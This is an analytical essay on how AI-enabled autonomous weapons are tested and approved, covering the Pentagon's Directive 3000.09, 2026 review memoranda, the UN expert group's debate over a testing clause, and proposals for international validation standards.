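| Changes | New tests after a change in the system's operating state | How much to test |

The directive's requirement on robustness is the strongest. An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what works, so testing against a fixed list of disguises would not satisfy the directive's wording. The mock enemy would need several attempts and would have to see the results of each before making the next. The requirement on interpretability is weaker, because a display can be easy to read without revealing that the system classified a target for a bad reason. The Patriot's display was easy to read when it showed a British Tornado as a missile.

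The weapon also has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. A drone with a jammed radio cannot reach the operator, so it has to stop. Testers should check that it does so when they jam both its radio and its satellite positioning.

The directive requires a senior review, in addition to the ordinary weapons review, for the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons, among other things. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.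 According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision made a vague process usable by adding a decision flowchart and a working group, but it placed no major new limits on the weapons.

The director of the Pentagon's operational test office belongs to the working group that advises on the review, but is not one of the officials who must approve the weapon. A poor test result can therefore reach those officials as advice without blocking their decision.

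The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Some such exception is reasonable, since people can also die when a weapon arrives late. But urgent need is most likely in a war, when mistakes do the most harm and the enemy may have changed the conditions since the weapon was tested. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver and, until the end of 2029, to submit a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

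Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or some had passed it in secret. Outsiders cannot tell which, or whether the review has ever stopped a bad weapon.

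### Autonomous by design or by policy

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whereas the GGE's characterisation depends on what a system can do. The difference matters for weapons that can operate either semi-autonomously or fully autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that armed forces restrict them to semi-autonomous use through doctrine and policy alone.

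The manufacturer of the SPICE-250 has said that whether the weapon may attack a second object, if it can't find the assigned one, depends on the user's policy. It also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. An army could approve such a weapon on evidence of how well it reaches an assigned target, then change a setting so that it chooses among objects nobody has assigned. The hardware and recognition model would be the same, but the earlier trials would not cover the new task. It is safer to test every mode the weapon is capable of, or to lock the untested ones so that a crew cannot switch them on.

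### Which changes need a new test

Software updates are the hardest part of approval for a weapon that learns. States generally accept that they should review a weapon again after a large enough modification, or when they get new information about its performance. Boulanin and colleagues find no agreement on how large a software change must be to require a new review. They cite two legal scholars, Farrant and Ford, who ask whether an existing missile becomes a new weapon or is merely upgraded when engineers give it a neural network that identifies targets more accurately. Some states and experts would require a review when the change affects how the law applies to the weapon. The missile would almost certainly need a review under that test, because it would distinguish targets in a new way.

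The directive's testing requirement covers any change in the system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning. It therefore mostly avoids a common criticism of such rules, that they apply to "substantial" changes without defining them. It is still difficult to decide how much testing each change needs. Repeating every trial would be very slow, and in the meantime crews would be using a model that the enemy had already learned to deceive. A token test would be quick but would make the rule worthless.

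Engineers can get some way by measuring the change directly. Suppose the army keeps 30,000 labelled pictures of tanks and tractors, and the old model got 600 of them wrong (2%). The engineers run the new model on the same pictures and find that its answer differs on 500. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of answers that differ.

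Before anyone checks the 500 pictures, the army knows that the new model's error rate on the full set is at most 2% + 1.7%, or 3.7%. People then check them and find that the new model is right on 440 and wrong on 60. It therefore makes 600 − 440 + 60 = 220 errors on the full set, a rate of about 0.7%.

The new model is clearly better on average, but all 60 new errors might be tractors with a front loader, which the old model labelled correctly and the new one marks as tanks. A change like that would affect distinction and should go back to the lawyer, however good the average is. A rule based on which errors have changed would be more useful than one based on how much of the code has changed.

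The comparison covers only conditions in the archive and provides little evidence about deliberate deception. Retraining may remove the weakness that one disguise exploited but create another, so the red team has to start again with the new model.

Weapons that learn during a mission are even harder to review, because no one can test the changed model before it acts. Austria, Germany and Switzerland have said that a weapon's learning must not let it exceed the limits its commander set. Boulanin and colleagues note that milder forms of learning, such as retraining a recogniser between missions on data from the last one, have received much less attention. Ukrainian companies prefer models that are quick to retrain, which suggests that these milder forms matter more at present than learning during a mission.

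### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum was meant to speed up AI adoption and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. As of 4 December, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision, so the requirements described above are those of the 2023 text.

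A yearly review is a good idea for rules about a technology that changes this fast, but the hurry is open to objection. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He asked what would offset the risks if a revision compressed testing and validation or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases. Using an adversarial input this way would take little effort, because it would need to work only once.

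Congress may write some rules itself. A Senate committee has approved provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The association links the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including Hegseth's 9 January instruction on the terms vendors must accept for the use of their AI models.

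### Ten days for a legal review

A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, is an example of faster approval. Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Pentagon components must share completed reviews and use one another's test data. Officials can give interim approval where testing suggests a low or manageable risk. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so the details may have changed, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

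The memorandum covers many systems that are not autonomous weapons, and it does not change the rules on when troops may use them. Several of its measures are sensible. Sharing test data saves money, and ten days may be enough to read a well-prepared file. The ten-day period also starts only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a determined lawyer could refuse to start it without the error rates.

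The directive's rule on repeated safety reviews is weaker. The services may not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". With a learned model, they often have to run the tests to find out whether there is a new risk. If they are allowed to test only after establishing a new risk, problems like the one with the front-loader tractors will go unnoticed. This rule would be less of a problem if any retrained model counted as a new configuration.

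The incentives also favour approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. An official who does not answer within 30 days can expect to be reported to Hegseth's office. The published summaries mention no requirement to explain an approval. Delay is a real risk when drones are attacking a base, and the memorandum is right to take it into account. But a reviewer who has to justify only refusals will probably refuse too seldom. Requiring a written reason for both decisions would be a simple remedy.

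### Who tests, and who keeps watching

The Pentagon is also reorganising the offices that buy and test autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is due to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests.

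Testers inside such a command would know how crews use the weapons and could run trials quickly after an update. But they would work for the organisation that wants the weapons in service. The Pentagon's operational test office is valuable largely because it is separate from the buyers, and testing by the command would lose that independence unless the office could still check the results.

The project's two leaders promised that "evidence will decide outcomes" and wrote that no system would be "declared ready on paper", in an October letter described by MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They named competitions, exercises and combat performance as the evidence. This is a good way to find out whether a drone works against a real enemy, but it is less suited to finding out whether the drone attacks the wrong things. A competition usually rewards targets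 hit, and after a strike in combat there may be nobody to identify what was hit. Competition organisers could correct this by putting tractors on the range and deducting points for each one that a drone attacks.

Evidence from combat also depends on someone collecting it. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

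Those principles come from a 2021 memo. The review's director described it as something the department wants implemented, not a formal instruction. The sample has only 10 projects, including decision aids and surveillance tools as well as weapons. Some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring yet. Even if the GAO had picked the 10 at random, three in ten would be consistent with between about 7% and 65% of all projects.

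In 2023 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams about the principles, had authority to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

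## The testing clause in the UN text on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Pentagon. The GGE has tried to write a testing rule that all 128 parties to the CCW could accept, and it put most of that rule into a single clause. The clause's wording changed four times between December 2025 and September 2026, and the changes would have substantially altered what testers had to do.

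The clause comes from the "rolling text", a draft that the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems introduced in 2024 and revised as states commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from 26 November 2024 onwards. Under the version of 18 December 2025, states "should" ensure that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do, and what effects to expect in different circumstances. They should do this partly by training crews and by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".

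Reaching Critical Will reported in January that some participants had noticed that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from this version. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted those terms and "explainability" restored, and suggested they could go in the paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects. The July draft put all four there. The ICRC called the requirements essential in its August working paper. It argued that, together with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, they put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

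The clause's number changed along with its content:

| Draft | Clause | Testing | Terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Box IV, paragraph 4 | realistic simulations | none of the four |
| 7 July 2026 | paragraph 39 | realistic and variable environments | all four |
| 11 August 2026 (chair's suggestions) | paragraph 40 | simulations, without "realistic" | all four |
| 3 September 2026 | paragraph 39 | no change announced | predictable, reliable, traceable |

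### Realistic or representative

The chair defended his August wording on the morning of 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript. He said it was ambiguous what counts as a realistic simulation, and that the drafting was meant to limit testing to simulations so that battlegrounds would not become testing grounds. (Some of these machine-made transcripts record an interpreter's words, so quotations from them may not be exact.)

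The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a good reason to keep trials of new weapons away from civilians. But a rule that really limited testing to simulations would also ban unarmed flights and trials on a range, which provide much better evidence. Suppose the army flies its drone 300 times without a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. It then runs 30,000 simulated flights, also without a failure. These lower the bound only if the army assumes the simulator and reality give different results less than 1% of the time, and 300 real flights are too few to establish that.

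If the clause required "realistic" simulations, a tester could reasonably be expected to stage some of the simulated scenes with a real drone and report how often the results differed. If it mentions only "simulations", a tester can use any simulator and skip that comparison. Car regulators already require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible.

Mexico and Australia asked for "realistic" to be restored, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Ukraine's delegate called evaluations based on realistic simulations pivotal and said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain asked whether simulations were needed if an army could establish a weapon's performance by other means, and proposed adding "when necessary". Britain's objection has some merit, since an army that has already flown its drone thousands of times over the district where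 it will be used may learn little more from a simulator. The army would still need one for scenes it cannot stage, such as the enemy's newest tanks under camouflage netting. Britain's wording would let each army decide when that need arises.

The ICRC proposed wording that included representativeness, and Mexico, Singapore and Panama supported it. Representativeness is a better requirement for a validator than realism, because a simulator can render trees in full detail and still show them only in summer. A delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security similarly proposed tests in "representative and anticipated" environments. Under that wording, a tester would have to list the places and conditions in which the army expects to fight, then show that the trials cover them in roughly the right proportions.

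Russia wanted the clause to refer to "simulations in the operational environment". An army could take this to permit an exercise at the front, which the chair wanted to avoid, though the wording may only be an awkward translation. Spain wanted to delete the details and keep only "conducting testing and evaluation", which a single trial in good weather could satisfy.

### What the four terms would require

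Russia's delegate said of the four terms that "we still do not understand exactly what they mean". He asked how anyone would apply them and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also pointed out that several of the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition. This was a fair criticism of the draft. On 3 September, a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions, which are recorded in a later United Nations transcript.

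She defined reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly. A tester can measure this by counting failures, once someone has specified the conditions and what counts as a failure.

She defines predictability as the ability to anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. This needs a different test, in which engineers write down a forecast before the trials begin. Suppose they forecast that the drone will misidentify 20% of vehicles in haze, and it then misidentifies 100 of 500. The drone is unreliable in haze but predictable, and its commander can keep it on the ground on hazy days. If the engineers had forecast 2%, the same 100 errors would show that the drone was also unpredictable, and a commander relying on that forecast would have sent it out in haze.

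Traceability means keeping enough of a weapon's inputs and outputs to reconstruct what it did. A tester could choose 50 past drone attacks at random and try to reproduce each drone's output from the stored image and the version of the model it was running. A drone that destroys its only recorder on impact would fail this test.

Explainability is the hardest of the four to test. The Nottingham delegate defined it as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance. This definition adds little beyond predictability and does not mention the reasons for an output, so a manufacturer could arguably meet it with a good table of error rates. A requirement to give reasons would be stronger, but people often fail to catch a model's mistakes even with an explanation, and some explanations of neural networks are false.

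Pakistan made the most complete argument for keeping all four terms. The draft called for people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate said they could do this only if the weapon's behaviour was predictable, and that the judgement would mean little unless the weapon then consistently behaved as predicted. He said traceability and explainability would be needed after an attack, to investigate it and hold somebody accountable. His explanation connected each term to a duty elsewhere in the text, and the chair recommended it to the other delegates.

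Other supporters differed in which terms they backed. Peru wanted all four, while Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability. Ukraine's delegate defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", arguing that any responsible commander would want them, but did not mention explainability or traceability.

Britain objected to "traceable" because some delegates seemed to think it meant tracing an attack back to the person responsible. In technical documents, Britain's delegate said, it usually means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. She thought this was close enough to explainability for the text to drop "traceable". She also wanted a weapon to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. This is sensible, because those people have time to study an explanation,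 unlike a crew under attack.

### An obligation to understand the weapon

The United States objected to the purpose of the clause. Its delegate said "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", arguing that IHL contains no such norm. He wanted each duty in the text connected to the existing rules on attack, and said the sub-paragraph with the four terms raised "serious concerns".

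He was right that no article of IHL requires states to understand their weapons in general. But the Utrecht delegate replied that predictability is implicit in the law, because an attacker who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot take proper precautions or judge whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. This seems a good answer to the American argument on predictability. It works less well for explainability, since a commander can foresee from a weapon's test record what it will do without knowing why.

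The United States proposed replacement wording that states "should, as appropriate" test a weapon to assess its reliability, including how well it identifies, selects and engages targets. This would be clearer for testers than the chair's text in one respect, because it names three functions they can score separately. If a drone performs each function correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 94% of attacks. A tester who had only the combined figure would not know which function to improve.

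The United States also wanted the bias clause to cover measures against bias that makes a weapon more likely to engage civilians or civilian objects. That would direct testers to the errors that matter most under IHL, such as mistaking tractors for tanks. However, the words "as appropriate" would let each state decide whether the testing clause applied to a particular weapon.

The American position looks odd beside the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires more of testers than the December UN text does. The UN text omits the directive's reference to adaptive adversaries, for example. But a government may refuse to commit internationally to something it already does as policy, because it can change or waive its own policy. Turkey had a similar concern and asked for a statement that the UN text creates no new legal obligations.

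### How predictable is "sufficiently" predictable?

In August the chair removed "adequately" from the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. Turkey objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which France had proposed. Britain suggested "sufficiently predictable".

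They were right, because under the rule of three the upper bound on a failure rate never reaches zero, so no amount of testing can show that a weapon is perfectly reliable. A tester applying an unqualified requirement would have to fail every weapon or privately decide how much reliability is enough.

The word "sufficiently" is vague. Australia's version was the most useful because it tied the word to a purpose. Under that version, a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its use complies with IHL. Testers can work backwards from those aims to decide how predictable a weapon must be.

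Take the farming district with forty tractors for every tank, and a drone that recognises 98% of tanks. Let f be the share of tractors that it marks as tanks, and t the certainty that a commander needs before an attack. The largest acceptable value of f is then

f = 0.98 × (1 − t) / (40 × t).

If a state needs only to be more likely right than wrong (t = 50%), f can be as high as about 2.5%. The army can demonstrate this, by the rule of three, if the drone makes no errors on about 120 tractors. If another state requires 95% certainty, f has to be below about 0.13%, which takes about 2,300 tractors without an error. Both states could say that their drone was sufficiently reliable, although one had tested it on almost twenty times as many tractors.

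Delegates had a similar argument about when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The December text called for one when a change had a "significant" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In September Britain preferred "material", a term more familiar to weapons reviewers, while the United Arab Emirates preferred "substantial" because it would spare states from reviewing minor changes. The United States wanted to limit the duty to changes that could make the weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which a state may use it. Whichever wording states choose, an army must measure which of a retrained model's errors have changed before it can apply the rule.

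### The last two days

The chair circulated his revised draft on the morning of 3 September. Under one change, states would ensure that a weapon "can be understood" instead of ensuring that people understand it. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that understanding is difficult to guarantee.

A tester could have checked compliance with the old wording by, for example, showing the crew 20 scenes, asking what the drone would do in each, and comparing their answers with its behaviour. The new wording requires only that the information is available and comprehensible. The Patriot officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shoot-down could have understood that his launchers were in automatic mode, but only the old wording would have required somebody to check that he did.

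The chair kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", nearly the opposite of what Britain had suggested. "Traceable" is easier to test than "explainable", since an auditor can check whether a record exists much more easily than whether an explanation is true. Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal, and the Nottingham delegate thought it left the other terms incomplete.

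Most delegations that spoke that day were willing to accept the draft, but several warned against weakening it further. Switzerland said more deletions could jeopardise the whole package. Norway's delegate called the text a "razor-thin landing zone" and said his country would find it hard to support anything weaker.

Nevertheless, the remaining three terms were deleted before the group adopted its report the following night. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but did not identify who insisted on this deletion. Both countries had objected to the sub-paragraph two days earlier.

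The consensus rule helps explain why the supporters gave way. To keep the terms, they would have had to refuse to adopt the report, which would have left them with nothing after three years of work. A state that sees no need for new rules can also threaten to block the report, and it has much less to lose. In September Russia told the committee preparing the Review Conference that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to another United Nations transcript.

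### What remains on testing

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch did not describe the report's wording on testing. When the chair presented the report to the preparatory committee, he said its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He mentioned neither testing nor any of the four terms, which is consistent with Human Rights Watch's account. The report therefore still requires weapons to be understandable, but neither account establishes whether it still names testing as a way to meet that requirement.

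The testing clause probably still uses "should". In the last of the United Nations transcripts, just before the adoption, Turkey listed several paragraphs that used "must". The list included the paragraph on legal reviews, by then numbered 37, but not paragraph 38, where the testing clause would be if the order had stayed the same. This is only a hint, because the list was not meant to be complete.

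Human Rights Watch also reported that the text no longer mentioned design and development. The December text had applied its rules to the design, development and use of weapons. This matters for testing because engineers can fix a fault fairly cheaply during development, but by the time an army finds it in use, the fault may already have killed somebody.

Part of the deleted content could return elsewhere in a future text. The Utrecht delegate had foreseen that the four terms might be deleted and suggested moving their substance to other paragraphs. She thought the existing wording already covered predictability, reliability and explainability in several places, but hardly covered traceability. She proposed that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. This was probably the most practical suggestion of the week, because it avoided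 the disputed word and was specific enough for an engineer to build from. In his revision the next morning, the chair instead cut the paragraph on investigations to what he considered essential.

### Two more years of talks

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Anews reports that the GGE has a new two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

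Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55% of its members. This majority was not enough to start negotiations because the CCW does not decide by vote. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Turkey had already said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

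Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a resolution of a UN General Assembly committee. It wants the instrument to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. To apply the ban on unpredictable weapons, states would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, a question they avoided in September by deleting the word.

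The ICRC's other proposals would make testing easier, even though they do not mention it. In August it suggested a ban on autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Its main reason was the risk to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. To use such a weapon lawfully, an army would have to test whether it could recognise a frightened person surrendering, perhaps half hidden or injured. Nobody has a representative collection of such scenes. A ban would remove the need for that test. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would similarly remove the need to recognise when a bus is carrying soldiers.

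### Could the clause ever serve as a standard?

The clause has never set a threshold, prescribed a method or named anyone to assess the results. Even the July draft, the most demanding of the 2026 texts, would have let a state choose its own trials, assess the results itself and keep them secret.

The lack of a numerical threshold is less serious than it sounds. The new UN rules for automated cars do not set a numerical safety standard either, and no single number would suit both a weapon that shoots down missiles over the open sea and one that searches for tanks among tractors. IHL also relies on words such as "feasible", which military manuals and courts have partly defined over time. The meaning of "sufficiently" could develop in the same way, but only if people could compare how different states applied it, and states can rarely see one another's tests.

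States in the CCW have also agreed on numerical limits. The technical annex to the convention's 1996 amended protocol on mines covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over a wide area. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. By the rule of three, an army could support the one-in-1,000 limit with 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

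A mine's timer does not have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, so its failure rate depends much less on its surroundings than an AI-enabled weapon's does. An equivalent limit for an AI-enabled weapon would have to specify the operating conditions in which it applies and what counts as a failure. States could agree on how to report these without agreeing on the limit itself. For example, they could commit to recording, before each trial, the conditions it covers, the number of encounters with civilian objects and the highest error rate they will accept. This would prevent an army from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, or at least allow its own investigators to tell if it had.

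The lack of an assessor is the most serious weakness. The car rules can work without a number because an approval authority can reject a manufacturer's argument. Under the UN text, the state that wants the weapon also decides whether it has tested it enough. Adding technical language or making the clause binding would still leave each state to judge its own compliance, unless the instrument gave that task to someone else.

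The September debate suggests that getting states to accept outside assessment would be difficult. The draft included a duty on states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of the law. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the mechanisms would be internal and that each state could design its own. Russia still called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and asked for its deletion. A government that rejects a duty to investigate its own weapons is unlikely to let foreigners examine them. Turkey said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which an outside assessor might well need to see.

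## A proposed international body for validation standards

Under the UN text, each state judges for itself whether it has tested a weapon enough, and the GGE has until 2028 to develop something stronger. In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed an approach that does not depend on a treaty, in which a standing international body would write validation standards for AI-enabled weapons and keep revising them.

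### A consortium instead of a treaty

The body would be a voluntary consortium of states, whose members would have a say in the criteria. It would cover any military system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. This scope is broader than LAWS, since it includes software that only recommends targets to a commander. It excludes the Harpy and the Patriot of 2003 because engineers wrote their rules by hand.

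Members would agree on behavioural benchmarks, standard tasks that measure what a weapon does, whatever kind of model it contains. For the drone that looks for tanks, a benchmark could be a series of encounters with tractors, scored by how many the drone marks as tanks. Members would also set thresholds for performance in changed conditions, such as a move from farmland to woodland, and document failures that emerge only after deployment. When one army discovered a fault in the field, the others could then test their own weapons for it.

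The proposal leaves the numbers to the consortium, but the form of a threshold would matter as much as the figure. Suppose a drone's recognition rate may fall by no more than 10 percentage points in new conditions. A drone that recognises 50% of tanks in familiar conditions and 45% in new ones would pass, while one that drops from 98% to 85% would fail despite being far better in both. Setting a minimum score for the worst tested condition would avoid this problem.

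Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a forum to a treaty because weapons and models change quickly. They have a point, since the GGE needed three years to agree on a text that contains no figures. Under their proposal, governments would run the tests with their own personnel, and they argue that states can set validation standards without disclosing sensitive details of their weapons.

### Self-testing and verification

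The same proposal suggests that the consortium could "coordinate audits, verify compliance" and serve as a reference point for certifying military AI. This is hard to reconcile with testing by each state's own staff. If a member reports only that its drone passed, the consortium can check only that the report is complete. To verify the result, outsiders would need access to the trials, the data or the weapon, and the proposal does not explain who would grant it.

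Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare their model to internet protocols and to the auditing of financial risk, but neither comparison helps much. Internet protocols spread without inspectors because a device that ignores them cannot exchange data with others, whereas a drone can fly just as well without meeting a validation standard. Financial auditors do verify compliance, but they can do so only because they have access to a firm's records.

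Some arrangements fall between blind trust and full inspection. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that states might eventually let outside parties observe a weapon in operation, or share its general characteristics without all the training data. An observer at an unarmed trial could count how many tractors were present and how many the drone marked, without seeing its software.

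A state could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each model it tests, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. If a drone later hit a bus, investigators with access to the army's files could use the fingerprint to check whether the drone was running the version that passed, but not whether the trials had been conducted honestly.

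### What governments and experts have already accepted

The consortium could build on *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. It summarises 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts drew up over nearly two years. The experts met in a "track 2" dialogue, an unofficial channel for academics and former officials, so the practices do not bind any government.

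The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), is the best available draft of the consortium's rules. It calls for test data from conditions as close as possible to those of use, red teams, and new tests before every move to a different environment. It also proposes that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", including whether an investigation should go beyond national jurisdiction, an idea Russia would presumably reject. But it contains no error rates. Even for generative AI in weapon control, it requires only that errors stay within "negligible limits", which the testers must specify.

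Governments have made similar promises in more general terms. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. States that endorse it should give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life. They should also make its data sources and design auditable by their own relevant defense personnel.

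By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration and were planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The commitments still formally exist, but a voluntary body that depends on one powerful sponsor can evidently lose that sponsor's support after an election.

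The REAIM summits began in 2023 as an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. The outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is the most specific on testing. REAIM (2026) invites states to tie each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated", which is close to requiring an operating envelope. It also asks them to keep audit trails and set up incident reporting. Sharing information with other states is voluntary, and the document suggests sharing policies and review methods, not test results.

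Support fell as the documents became more practical. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's text, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's RSIS. More than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China. Neither country endorsed the third. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia, Israel or India.

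The summit also did not adopt two recommendations from its own expert commission, calling for a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. Together they would have been much like the proposed consortium. RSIS thinks states were wary of the resources that new multilateral platforms need.

### NATO's certificates for AI and for flight

NATO has tried to turn its AI principles into a certification standard. In its 2021 AI strategy, it committed its members to testing AI throughout its life cycle, including through NATO or national certification procedures. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on the standard in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to complete it by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), last revised on 30 November, lists the start of this work but not its completion. NATO may have finished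 the standard without adding it to the timeline, but in July 2024 it was still planning to develop a baseline of best practices for testing and certifying AI.

Even when finished, the certificate would give little indication of whether a weapon can tell a tank from a tractor. NATO describes it as a "process standard", so it would examine how a team develops a system but would not set an acceptable error rate. Project leaders assess their own adherence to the principles, and member states may adopt the board's tools or ignore them. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That instruction is reasonable for office software, but for a weapon somebody has to decide which barriers are necessary.

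NATO has had a technical standard for larger drones since 2009, but it concerns flight. STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, including requirements for the landing gear, the navigation lights and what the aircraft does when it loses its data link. If a national authority certifies that a drone complies, other NATO countries that have ratified the standard should give it streamlined approval to fly in their airspace, although they can enter national reservations.

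STANAG 4671 shows that countries can share requirements, leave certification to national authorities and still trust one another's certificates. Easier access to one another's airspace gives them a reason to do so. But the standard does not cover target selection, so a drone could meet every requirement and still classify all tractors as tanks. It does not even cover sensing and avoiding other aircraft, which its drafters considered mainly an operational question.

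The standard also took five years to write, from a NATO meeting in 2004 to the first edition, even though France offered its national standard as a starting point. The French standard drew on European civil rules for light aeroplanes. No equivalent rules exist for target recognition.

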